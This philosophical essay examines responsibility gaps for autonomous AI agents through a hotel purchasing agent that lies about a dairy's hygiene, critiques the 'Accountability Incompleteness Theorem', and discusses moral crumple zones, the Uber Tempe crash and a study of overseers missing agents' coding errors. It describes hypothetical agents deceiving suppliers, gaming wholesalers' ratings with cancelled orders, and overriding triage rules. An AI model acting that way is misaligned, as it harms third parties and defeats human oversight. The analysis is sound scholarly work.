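A public accountability gap opens when officials cannot explain a decision to citizens. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how power over individual cases has moved from officials who met the public to programmers and data analysts, many of them at private contractors that may refuse to disclose how their systems work. The dairy and the hotel are both private businesses, so no such gap exists between them. But the false claim could reach the city's food inspectors, and their software could then order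 an urgent inspection of the dairy. If the software belonged to a contractor and no official could explain the order, the dairy would also face a public accountability gap.

The active responsibility gap arises before any harm occurs, when the people who build or use AI do not realise that they have a duty to prevent it, or lack the ability or motivation to do so. The manager may believe that checking the agent's emails is the developer's job. Another manager might know that it is the hotel's job, but have no training in how to do it and little motivation because their boss wants cheaper milk.

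Capping an agent's autonomy is a poor remedy for most of this. An agent that asked permission for every email could still be unable to explain its choice of words, and a manager who did not understand the duty to check might approve every email. Closing the active responsibility gap would also narrow the culpability gap, because a manager who knows that the hotel must check the emails can no longer plead ignorance.

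### Payment without punishment

Danaher defended some responsibility gaps in 2022. His earlier paper, *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), describes one that money cannot fill. When people suffer harm, they look for a culprit who deserves punishment. Danaher cites experiments in which people punished those who broke a group's rules, even at a cost to themselves, and others in which they matched the punishment to the offender's blame. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, but they are not fit to be punished. Danaher thinks their makers often won't be either, because punishment requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, not just carelessness. Large teams build sophisticated robots, so any remaining blame may be spread thinly among many people. The result is a gap in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it.

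Danaher considers compensation a much easier problem, which strict liability, an employer's liability for its workers or a social insurance fund could solve. But the dairy's owner could be fully compensated and still feel that someone had done wrong and gone unpunished.

Danaher acknowledges that people who believe in punishment because offenders deserve it should see no injustice when nobody is to blame, since no guilty person has escaped. The danger is that people who still want to punish someone may lose faith in the law or choose a scapegoat. After the Second World War, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for crimes committed by troops in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. On a much smaller scale, the hotel might dismiss its purchasing manager to satisfy the dairy.

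The retribution gap is a reason to protect people from undeserved blame. Danaher suggests it may also be an opportunity for those who want criminal justice to focus less on retribution, and does not present it as an objection to autonomous robots. The gap would support a limit on robots' autonomy only if satisfying the desire to punish were worth more than the good the robots do. That is very hard to believe of a self-driving car that kills fewer people than human drivers do.

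### Tracing blame to an earlier decision

A drunk driver may be unable to steer at the moment of a crash but could have decided not to drive. Some philosophers therefore trace responsibility for a harm that someone could not control to an earlier decision that they could control. On this view, responsibility for the email likewise traces back to the manager's decision to let the agent send email unsupervised, even though the manager was asleep when it was sent.

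The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes a similar case with a driver who has epilepsy. The driver knows a seizure is possible, drives anyway, has one and injures a cyclist. According to the chapter, the driver is responsible despite having had no control over the car, because the driver helped to cause the accident, knew about the risk and was able to weigh it. The chapter argues that the same is true of a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the owner of a self-driving car.

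But people can be blamed for the results of an earlier decision only as far as the decision itself deserved blame. If the driver had gone ten years without a seizure and a doctor had approved the return to driving, few people would blame the driver for the cyclist's injuries. Tracing identifies which decision to judge, but not whether it was a bad one. The chapter can avoid this difficulty because it calls people responsible if they are proper candidates for punishment, even if they turn out not to deserve any. The dairy's owner wants to know whether someone did wrong, and so still needs to know whether the decision was bad.

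Foresight raises a similar problem. The chapter argues that users do not have to foresee a particular accident, because the kinds of accident a machine can cause are limited. Anyone who uses a self-driving car knows, or ought to know, that it might hit a cyclist. Likewise, the manager did not have to foresee the story about the dairy's hygiene, or even know that the dairy existed. It would be enough to know that agents sometimes lie when they bargain, as the agent in Andon Labs's simulated vending machine business did.

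The best reply is that blame depends on how specifically people must be able to foresee the harm. If it is enough to foresee that something may go wrong, they are to blame for almost everything their agents do, but if they must foresee the exact wording of an email, they are to blame for almost nothing. A reasonable test is whether the harm can be foreseen in enough detail for a careful person to know which precaution to take. If the hotel can foresee that its agent may lie about other businesses, it can check messages that mention them, whereas if it can foresee only that the agent may do harm, its only precaution is to leave the agent switched off. According to the chapter, there may still be nobody to blame where nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

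### Answering for a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, grants Matthias and Sparrow their assumption that responsibility requires control but argues that the commander has some control. Under the paper's demanding definition, a person controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen in any of them without that order.

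By this definition, the manager does not control whether the agent lies about this particular dairy. With the same instructions on a slightly different night, it might have lied about another dairy or about nobody. But the manager does control a broader outcome, in which the agent is running and may or may not lie about somebody, because this outcome occurs whenever the manager starts the agent and only then. Himmelreich calls this outcome probabilistic and argues that controlling it is enough to make someone responsible for taking a risk.

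For comparison, Himmelreich describes a killer who has two victims and a machine that will kill one of them at random. The killer switches it on and the first victim dies. The killer did not control which of them died, but this is no defence. Still, the killer meant to kill someone and the manager meant only to buy milk, so Himmelreich adds a case with good intentions. The leader of a mountain rescue team sends rangers on a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. The leader may not deserve blame, but has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise to the families, which Himmelreich calls being answerable. The leader would also deserve blame if the decision was reckless or negligent.

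Sparrow could object that control over the broader outcome amounts to little more than control over whether to start the agent. Himmelreich's argument requires little more than that. It shows that someone can still control the risk when an agent chooses its own steps, which refutes premise 3 if the premise means that nobody controls anything relevant. It does not show that the manager deserves blame, because that also depends on what the manager knew and how carefully they acted.

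Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates no such gap, because moral responsibility is a flexible process that can adapt to new kinds of technology. *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the philosophical debate, describes one way this can work: some apparent gaps in blame shrink if people meet other demands of responsibility, such as the demand for reasons. The overview also gives the most effective reply, which is that if responsibility takes several forms, one form may not make up for the absence of another. The manager's explanation may satisfy a dairy owner who wanted reasons, but it doesn't help one who wanted someone to blame. Tigard's approach therefore supports the reworded premise 1, which asks for explanation and repair, more than it supports the claim that there is always someone to blame.

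### Blaming the firm

According to the handbook chapter, when many people have contributed to a harm, an investigation may fail to establish how much each is to blame, even though several are at fault.

The philosopher Philip Pettit has described a more troubling possibility, in which a group makes a bad decision through a procedure that gives each member a good defence. *Responsibility Gaps* recounts his example of a committee in an employee-owned firm deciding whether to cut pay to fund safety measures. Similarly, three managers at the hotel might agree to run the purchasing agent overnight only if its payments are secure, its emails are reliable and staff can undo its mistakes in the morning. Each manager doubts a different condition, so all three would vote against running the agent. But they vote on each condition separately, and each passes by two votes to one, so the agent runs. If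 it then lies about the dairy, every manager can truthfully say that the decision to run it contradicted their own judgement.

Pettit and List would hold the firm itself responsible in such cases. The hotel could meet List's conditions for responsibility, since its managers had the relevant evidence between them and it could have adopted a better voting procedure. Blaming the hotel is then more than a way of blaming its staff, because the fault lay in how the hotel combined their judgements.

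The philosopher Isaac Taylor doubts that blaming groups will fill many of the responsibility gaps that AI creates. Taylor argues that existing models of collective responsibility either do not fit these cases or leave in place many of the drawbacks of having nobody to blame. Danaher's account of the 2008 financial crisis illustrates the second problem, because fines on banks did not satisfy a public that wanted individual bankers punished. Group responsibility is also limited by what the group could have known. A firm can have more information than any one of its employees, but not information that it could not have obtained from any of its people, records or suppliers.

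### Three hotels with the same agent

Three versions of the hotel example show how much blame depends on what people knew. In each, the agent has the same tools and instructions, and nobody reads its emails before they go out.

The first hotel is reckless. The developer has warned it that the agent invents facts about other businesses, and two suppliers have already complained. The hotel still turns off a filter that blocks unverified claims, because the filter slows down bargaining. The agent then sends the email about the dairy's hygiene. The agent's autonomy excuses nobody here, and almost every writer in this debate would find someone to blame. Sparrow assigns responsibility to whoever uses a system despite an acknowledged limitation, Königs blames the engineer who releases a vehicle without considering its dangers, and the hotel's conduct meets even Danaher's high standard for punishment.

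The second hotel has tested its agent for months, keeps the filter on and promptly corrects any mistake it finds. The tests indicate that one email in 40,000 will still contain a false claim about another business. The agent sends about 100 emails a night, so the hotel expects one such claim every 400 nights, and the first one harms the dairy.

Matthias would say that the statistic settles nothing, but people can use it to see exactly what they need to argue about. To save money, the hotel exposed other businesses to a known risk without giving them a say, and it has to justify that decision. It deserves some blame if a second filter would have been cheap, but it has done nothing wrong if human buyers tell more lies than the agent does. The developer has a harder question to answer, because if 1,000 hotels use the agent in the same way, it will send two or three false claims every night.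 The developer can be practically certain of this without knowing who the victims will be.

Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare such failures to the collapse of a bridge whose builders took every reasonable precaution. They accept that nobody is to blame, provided that the technology reduces risk overall, does not concentrate it unfairly on particular people, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but reply that engineers have settled what precautions are reasonable for bridges and nobody has yet done so for AI. This is a serious practical problem, but it concerns how careful the hotel had to be. Particular people considered this very harm and decided to risk it, and others can judge whether they decided well. That remains true even if someone calls the result a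 responsibility gap because the agent lied and perhaps nobody deserves blame.

The third hotel is just as careful, but its agent fails in a way that nobody has seen from any agent, in testing or in use. The agent works out that the wholesalers' software rates each dairy by how often customers cancel orders for its milk. It places dozens of small orders for the dairy's milk and cancels them minutes later. The software marks the dairy as a bad risk, the wholesalers sell off its milk at a discount, and the agent buys it. The filter blocks nothing, because none of the messages contains a false statement.

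This comes close to a case where nobody is to blame. The hotel took precautions against the dishonesty it knew about, and no precaution that anyone would have recommended at the time would have stopped this scheme. Tracing responsibility back leads to a decision that was reasonable given the evidence. Blaming the firm doesn't help either, since nobody inside or outside it had the missing information.

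Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap as a case in which an agent that cannot itself be responsible does something, nobody else is responsible for it, and a human who did the same thing would be. The last condition excludes pure accidents, for which a human would not deserve blame either. It also means that the agent must do something recognisably wrong, and most recognisable wrongs are old ones. Traders in financial markets, for example, have misled others by placing orders they intended to cancel, so a critic could say that an agent's developer should have tested for similar tricks. A less familiar wrong is harder to foresee, but it is also less obvious that a human would deserve blame for it. A true gap therefore requires conduct that is plainly wrong but takes a form that no careful person would have thought to guard against.

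Such a gap also tends not to last. Once the scheme with the cancelled orders becomes public, the next hotel it harms will be in the same position as the first or second. But someone has to discover the scheme and tell others, which the hotel or the developer might prefer not to do. An agent with more freedom will probably also find more new ways to cause harm, and that is the best argument left for premise 3. But the agent was equally autonomous in all three hotels, and it was hard to find anyone to blame only in the third, so a ceiling on autonomy would have stopped all three agents to prevent a problem that one of them caused.

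### The same failure by a human buyer

Suppose the third hotel had employed an experienced buyer with excellent references, and this buyer had invented the scheme with the cancelled orders. The hotel would have foreseen and controlled no more than it did with the agent, so it would deserve no more blame, but the buyer would deserve a great deal. Replacing the buyer with an agent therefore removes a person who could have been a fitting target of blame, and does not by itself make anyone else a more fitting one. Matthias and Sparrow were right to notice this difference between agents and employees.

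Human organisations nevertheless produce harms for which nobody deserves blame. A buyer might warn the wholesalers about the dairy in good faith, relying on a laboratory report that was wrong because of an undetectable machine fault. The three managers who voted on separate conditions could have hired a dishonest buyer by the same procedure. Hotels manage such risks by setting spending limits and requiring a second signature for large payments, but still let employees do most of their work alone.

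The dairy also would not have depended on the buyer for much besides someone to blame. A buyer could hardly afford to pay for all the lost milk, and the wholesalers would want to hear from the hotel before they trusted the dairy again.

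## A proposed theorem that puts a number on the limit

*The Accountability Horizon* offers a way to calculate the degree of autonomy that premise 3 leaves unspecified. Its "Accountability Incompleteness Theorem", published in April 2026, concerns groups in which people and AI agents influence one another. It states that once the agents exceed a certain level of autonomy, there are some group outcomes for which no division of responsibility can meet four conditions. An organisation that had to meet all four would then face what the paper calls "a formal ceiling on deployable autonomy".

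The paper compares the theorem to Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting system can satisfy a short list of fairness conditions, but acknowledges that its result holds only within a particular mathematical model. Whether the theorem limits real agents therefore depends on how well the model and the four conditions describe accountability.

### How the model measures autonomy

In the model, each AI agent has several scores between 0 and 1. Two of these scores determine whether a group exceeds the ceiling, and the ceiling depends only on how many members influence one another.

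Executive autonomy, X, is the probability that the agent does something its human supervisor would not approve. An action counts as approved if the supervisor would have chosen it in the same situation with a probability above a small threshold, which is 2.5% when there are 20 possible actions. X measures departure from the supervisor's choices, so an agent that places exactly the orders the hotel's manager would have placed has an X of 0, even if nobody watches it.

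Epistemic autonomy, E, measures how far the agent's beliefs are independent of the supervisor's:

E = 1 − I / H

H is the entropy of the agent's beliefs, which measures how uncertain an observer with no information would be about them. I is the mutual information between the agent's beliefs and the supervisor's, which measures how much knowing the supervisor's beliefs would reduce that uncertainty. If the purchasing agent has only the information the manager gave it, E is 0. If it has learned about the wholesalers from sources the manager never sees, E is close to 1.

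The product X × E represents the part of the agent's behaviour that both departs from what the supervisor would approve and comes from beliefs the supervisor cannot infer. An agent with an X of 0.5 and an E of 0.8 has a product of 0.4. The model also includes a score for how far an agent's goals differ from its supervisor's, but the theorem doesn't use it, so an agent opposed to the hotel's goals could have the same product as one that shares them.

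The theorem applies only where humans and AI agents form a feedback loop, in which influence passes from a person to one or more agents and back to the same person. If the manager corrects the agent's offers during a negotiation and the agent adapts, they form a loop with two members. The number of members in the smallest such loop is n, and L is the lowest value of X × E among the AI agents in a loop with a human. The model also assumes that a loop settles into a single stable pattern, which rules out cases such as two agents endlessly outbidding each other.

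### Four axioms and a proof

*The Accountability Horizon* divides the responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, which may go to AI agents as well as to people. A legitimate division has to satisfy four axioms:

1. Causation: a member may bear a share only if its action changed the probability of the outcome.
2. Foresight: a member's share may not exceed the probability of the outcome, given the member's action and what the member knew at the time.
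3. Non-triviality: at least one share must reach some fixed minimum.
4. Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

The foresight axiom quantifies part of premise 2. Under it, someone who could foresee an outcome with a probability of 0.3 may bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility for it. Completeness is a strong form of premise 1, because it requires all of the responsibility to be divided among people and agents.

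The proof concerns an outcome that the loop as a whole produces, so nobody outside the loop affects the outcome's probability. The causation axiom then implies that only the loop's members can bear a share of the responsibility.

To foresee the outcome, a member has to predict what the AI agents in the loop will do, and at least a fraction L of each agent's behaviour comes from beliefs that others cannot infer. The agents face the same limit, since the outcome also depends on how other members react to them. The paper concludes that no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − L. The foresight axiom then limits each share to 1 − L, and n shares together cannot exceed n(1 − L). Since completeness requires them to add up to 1:

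n(1 − L) ≥ 1, and therefore L ≤ 1 − 1/n

In a loop of one physician and two AI agents, n is 3 and the ceiling is about 0.667. If L is 0.70, each member can bear at most 0.30 of the responsibility, so all three can bear 0.90. Nobody can bear the remaining 0.10, because people outside the loop had no effect on the outcome and each member already bears as much as its foresight allows. This contradiction does not depend on the non-triviality axiom. The ceiling rises from 0.5 for a loop of two to 0.9 for a loop of ten, because a larger loop has more members to share the responsibility.

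Audits do not change the calculation, because they do not change what anyone could foresee at the time of the action. A tool that helped the supervisor predict the agent's beliefs would lower E, which the paper counts as a reduction in autonomy. The hotel could therefore get below the ceiling by understanding its agent better, without restricting what the agent may do.

### A hospital, a trading floor and a government office

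*The Accountability Horizon* applies the formula to three imagined systems with illustrative autonomy scores. One is a hospital with five physicians and three AI agents. Its smallest loop that includes a human runs from a diagnostic model to a treatment recommender, then to a physician and back. The diagnostic model's product is 0.30 × 0.85, or 0.255, and the treatment recommender's is 0.25 × 0.70, or 0.175, so L is 0.175. Another is a trading floor with ten traders and compliance officers and eight trading agents, where L is 0.621. If X and E each move a fifth of the way to 1, the trading floor's L rises to 0.70, which is above the ceiling.

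| System | n | L | Ceiling | Most the shares can add up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 3 | 0.175 | 0.667 | 2.475 |
| Trading floor | 3 | 0.621 | 0.667 | 1.137 |
| Trading floor with more autonomy | 3 | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.900 |

The hospital calculation leaves out the most worrying agent, the one that allocates resources. The paper introduces the problem with an AI system that reallocates ventilators against the physicians' triage rules, after which a patient dies. The resource-allocating agent has an executive autonomy of 0.80, far higher than the other two, but its only loop is with another AI agent, so its score does not count towards L.

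In the government office, 20 elected officials and staff review everything that four AI systems produce, and the systems do not adapt to the officials' reactions before the officials decide. Without a feedback loop, the theorem sets no limit, however autonomous the systems are. The paper advises other organisations to avoid small loops too, for instance by preventing agents from adapting to reviewers' responses while the reviewers are still deciding.

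Under this exemption, the hotel has no loop and no ceiling while the manager sleeps, because nobody there reacts to the agent. If the manager stayed up to correct the agent's offers, there would be a loop of two and a ceiling of 0.5. The theorem would then restrict the supervised agent and exempt the unsupervised one, which is the opposite of what premise 4 requires. Counting the wholesalers' staff as members of the loop, since they answer the agent's emails, would restore the ceiling, but it would also make the people the agent deceived candidates for a share of the responsibility.

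The paper also tests the formula on 3,000 randomly generated systems, each with five humans and five AI agents. Among those with a suitable loop, every system above the ceiling had unassigned responsibility and none below it did. This result was guaranteed because the program calculated the unassigned part as 1 − n(1 − L), which is positive exactly when L is greater than 1 − 1/n. The paper presents these tests only as a check on the model's internal consistency. To learn whether the model fits real systems, researchers would have to measure the autonomy of deployed agents.

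### Rare accidents

Several objections follow from the paper's own definitions. For example, the foresight axiom compares a share of responsibility with a probability, and most accidents are improbable.

Suppose a driver glances at a phone, which carries a 1% chance of causing a crash, and the car crashes. Under the axiom, the driver can bear at most 1% of the responsibility. If nobody else contributed, the other 99% goes unassigned, even though the case involves one person, no AI and no feedback loop. In the case of the careful hotel, whose agent was likely to make one false claim every 400 nights, the manager who switched the agent on that evening could bear at most 0.25%.

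The axioms can therefore conflict at any level of autonomy, even zero. The paper claims that a legitimate division of responsibility always exists below the ceiling, but its proof assumes that the members' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1. In the driver's case they add up to 0.01. The claim that systems without loops are always governable relies on the same method of division, so it fails for the same reason.

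Low scores are even less reassuring because L is the lowest product in the system. A hospital could add to its loop a program that only forwards messages. The program would never depart from what the physicians approve, so L would fall to zero, but nobody would be better at foreseeing what the other agents do.

Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that juries in American negligence cases also consider how likely an injury was, but weigh this together with how severe it might be and what precautions the defendant could have taken. Most state courts do not require the exact injury to have been foreseeable. A driver can therefore be negligent for taking even a small chance of killing someone, and the driver's liability is not reduced because the chance was small.

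To support the axiom, *The Accountability Horizon* cites proportional causation, under which liability rises with the probability that the defendant's action caused the harm. That probability is different from the one in the axiom. A court looking back at the crash may be certain that the driver caused it, even though a crash was unlikely when the driver picked up the phone.

The axiom may also reward ignorance, because it depends on what people knew. A manager who left the developer's warnings unread could face a lower limit than one who read them. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, show how a formal model can avoid this. They describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is zero if it is calculated from what the doctor believed, but high if it is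 calculated from what the doctor should have known and would have found by checking the patient's blood pressure.

### Common failures

The proof limits foresight to 1 − L by treating a lack of information about an event as a reason to assign it a low probability. But someone who knows nothing about how a fair coin will land still assigns heads a probability of 0.5. Likewise, if 60% of an agent's negotiations include a false claim, the manager can foresee a false claim in the next one with a probability of 0.6, however independent the agent's beliefs are. If L were 0.70, the proof would limit the manager's foresight to 0.30 at most.

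The paper's appendix includes the missing quantity, which is the outcome's base rate, or how probable the outcome is overall. The appendix derives the limit for one human and one AI agent by starting from the base rate and adding a term for what the human knows. The main proof then uses a limit that omits the base rate.

This limit cannot be right in general. If all outcomes are sorted into two types, harm and no harm, then anyone who doesn't affect the probability of harm doesn't affect the probability of no harm either. So if nobody outside the loop affects the probability of harm, the limit of 1 − L applies to both probabilities. With L at 0.70, neither could exceed 0.30, but the two must add up to 1. The same contradiction arises whenever L is above 0.5. Because a loop has at least two members, the theorem never sets its ceiling on L below 0.5. For outcomes sorted this way, the limit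 therefore leads to this contradiction in every case where the theorem rules out accountability.

A corrected proof would have to include the base rate of the harm. Autonomy would still matter, because a manager who can tell what an agent is about to do can foresee even a rare harm. But the limit would depend on how common the harm is, so it could no longer be calculated from the size of the loop alone.

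### The firm outside the loop

The theorem also needs to exclude everyone outside the loop. According to the appendix, outsiders have no effect on the outcome because their actions don't change the rules for how members respond to one another. But outsiders can still change the inputs that members respond to. In the paper's hospital example, the resource allocator is outside the physician's loop but sends its output to the treatment recommender, which is inside it. A change in that output could change the recommendation and therefore what happens to the patient.

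The most important party the model leaves out is the deployer. The model includes people and programs but no firms, and it takes the deployment of the agents as given. But the wholesalers would never have received the false email if the hotel had not deployed its agent, so the hotel's decision made a difference. Including the hotel would not remove the foresight axiom, but it could change the total. With three members and an L of 0.70, the hotel could take the unassigned tenth if it could foresee the outcome with a probability of at least 0.10.

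The model allows software, but not firms, to carry responsibility. Two of the three members of the hospital's loop are AI agents, so a division could satisfy all four axioms and still leave most of the responsibility with programs that cannot compensate the patient's family. If only people could bear responsibility, a physician who was the only human in a loop would have to bear all of it. Because the physician's share could not exceed 1 − L, the ceiling on autonomy would be zero. The paper's figure of 0.667 is therefore not the highest level of autonomy at which people can remain fully responsible.

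### Shares that need not add up to one

The completeness axiom treats responsibility as a fixed quantity, so the more one person bears, the less is left for everyone else. Chockler and Halpern don't assume this. In their model, a voter's degree of responsibility for an election result is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before the voter's own vote became decisive. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, every winning vote is decisive, so each of the six voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. The degrees add up to 6 in the close election and 11/6 in the unanimous one.

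They define blame as the degree of responsibility a person could expect to have, given the possibilities the person considered before acting. In one example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The one with the live bullet is fully responsible for the death and the others are not responsible at all, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Their model lets foresight affect blame without requiring the shares to add up to a fixed total. It leaves out intentions and the alternatives people had, so it does not settle how much blame anyone morally deserves.

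The law often does not follow the theorem's axioms either. Strict liability does not depend on foresight. Under joint and several liability, a court can hold each defendant liable for the whole of an indivisible harm, so one defendant may owe far more than the foresight axiom would allow.

*The Accountability Horizon* cites joint and several liability as a precedent for the shared accountability it considers necessary above the ceiling. It adds that the impossibility "dissolves entirely" if the causation axiom requires only that the group as a whole contributed to the outcome, an idea it associates with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics. But under the model's arithmetic, the foresight axiom would still limit each member's share, so that axiom would have to change too. The ceiling therefore depends on a choice to assign responsibility to individuals in proportion to what each could foresee.

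The paper leaves dividing responsibility among groups to later work, but *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) already contains a method. It calculates how blameworthy a group is, then divides the blame among individuals using the Shapley value, a game theory formula based on how much each member adds to the groups it could be part of.

An organisation above the ceiling has options besides reducing autonomy. According to the paper, it could leave some responsibility unassigned. If assigning half were enough, the ceiling for a loop of three would rise from 0.667 to 0.833. It could also give up the causation and foresight axioms and designate a human overseer to bear a share of responsibility regardless of what that person caused or foresaw. Blaming an overseer this way would often be unfair, but a firm that had agreed beforehand to answer for its agent would have much less reason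 to complain. The paper's options therefore allow for a condition on autonomy, such as this prior agreement, instead of a cap.

### What the theorem shows about blame

Groups of people can also leave nobody individually responsible, as the three managers did when they voted separately on each condition for running the agent. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that, when the participants have perfect information, a procedure avoids such gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", which selects one person to choose among all the available options. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that any procedure that prevents responsibility from being diffused must also be an elected dictatorship. The managers could have avoided the gap by electing one of themselves to make the decision, without changing the agent's autonomy.

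Only the theorem's point about blame survives these objections. If people deserve blame only to the extent that each of them could foresee an outcome, a terrible outcome that was hard to foresee may leave them deserving little blame, even in total. More autonomy can make this worse by making an agent harder to predict. Matthias argued something close to this in 2004, and the hotel whose agent invented the scheme with the cancelled orders is an example.

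The theorem does not show that the hotel should have kept its agent below a certain score. Blame that nobody can bear is a failure of accountability only if all blame must go to someone. The completeness axiom assumes this, and nothing in the proof supports it. The hotel's foresight also does not limit how much it can do for the dairy afterwards. Even if it put the chance of a false email at 1 in 400, it can still pay for all of the lost milk and correct the claim with every wholesaler that received it.

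## Whether a human supervisor makes anyone more accountable

According to premise 4, human supervision ensures that someone can foresee and control what an agent does. If that is wrong, a limit on autonomy would deprive businesses of unsupervised agents without giving the dairy anyone better placed to answer for its loss.

Suppose the hotel responds to the dairy's complaint by hiring a night clerk who must approve each of the agent's emails before it goes out. The next time the agent lies about a supplier, the clerk will have approved the email. How much this helps the dairy depends on what the clerk can find out about an email, and on whether the approval gives the hotel and the developer an excuse.

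### Blame for the nearest person

The clerk might do little except take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people wrongly hold a human responsible for the failure of an automated system when that person had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

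One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the reactor's core melted, and newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but their control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the blocked pipe that started the accident.

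Aviation rules can direct blame to the operator. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, even when software does most of the flying. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Elish argues that this left only the pilots to blame for the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic, which killed 228 people. The autopilot had handed over control as designed, and the certification rules did not cover a failure in the handover itself.

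Elish chose these cases to illustrate a pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. They also concern public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. By contrast with the people in Elish's cases, its technicians escaped blame, partly because they could not detect the error and partly because the press covered the story only after months of inquiries had pointed to the manufacturer. The hotel's clerk would be more likely to be blamed if the dairy went public the next morning, when the record of the clerk's approval might be all that anyone knew.

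### The crash in Tempe

Elish also discusses a crash whose legal consequences were still undecided in 2019. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reconstructed the last six seconds before the collision. The times in the table come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

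| Seconds before impact | Uber's driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", discarding her earlier positions at each switch | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Detects an emergency but holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up moments later |
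| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow the car gently | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Starts to steer left, at 39 mph |

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During that second, the system relied on the driver to notice the danger without a warning. Uber had also disabled Volvo's standard emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

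Vasquez still had some control. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. But Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat and she was reading messages on a work phone, but on either account she was not watching the road.

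The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately and had done too little about complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. The NTSB concluded from earlier research that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and that they get worse as the automation gets more reliable.

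Uber settled with Herzberg's family within 11 days on undisclosed terms (Vanian, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*, 2018). The local prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, so they referred the decision about charging the company to another county's attorney, Polk (2019), who found no basis for criminal liability and gave no reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Houck's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

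Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. She had one important task and enough time to do it, so she deserved some of the blame. But she did not design the delay, disable Volvo's braking or remove the second operator, and nobody faced criminal charges for those decisions.

Her presence also contributed little to the other things a victim's family might want. Uber paid the settlement, and federal investigators explained the crash, relying heavily on data from Uber. Uber also made the changes that made another such death less likely. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's braking switched on, put two operators in each car and installed cameras that sent an alert when a driver looked away for several seconds.

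The safety driver did give prosecutors someone to charge. A firm should not station people beside its machines so that courts will have someone to convict, though this may look like an advantage of supervision to anyone troubled by Danaher's retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. A better reason to have a safety driver was to reduce risk, since an attentive one might have saved Herzberg's life, but that reason does not depend on accountability.

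### Whether overseers notice what agents get wrong

Experiments with AI agents suggest that the hotel's clerk would miss a lot. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made automatic checks fail in two others, and had an error that the checks did not detect in the remaining two. The instructions warned participants that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. Before handing over the code, participants could read it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

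Participants readily noticed errors when the checks failed. When the checks passed, they missed the error in 43 of 71 tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors that the checks missed, and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

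The experiment also suggests that vigilance fades quickly. When a hidden error immediately followed a task whose checks had failed, participants found it in 12 of 24 cases. When they had completed one correct task in between, they found it in only 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but vigilance may fade further in practice, because a clerk would normally approve hundreds of accurate emails between false claims.

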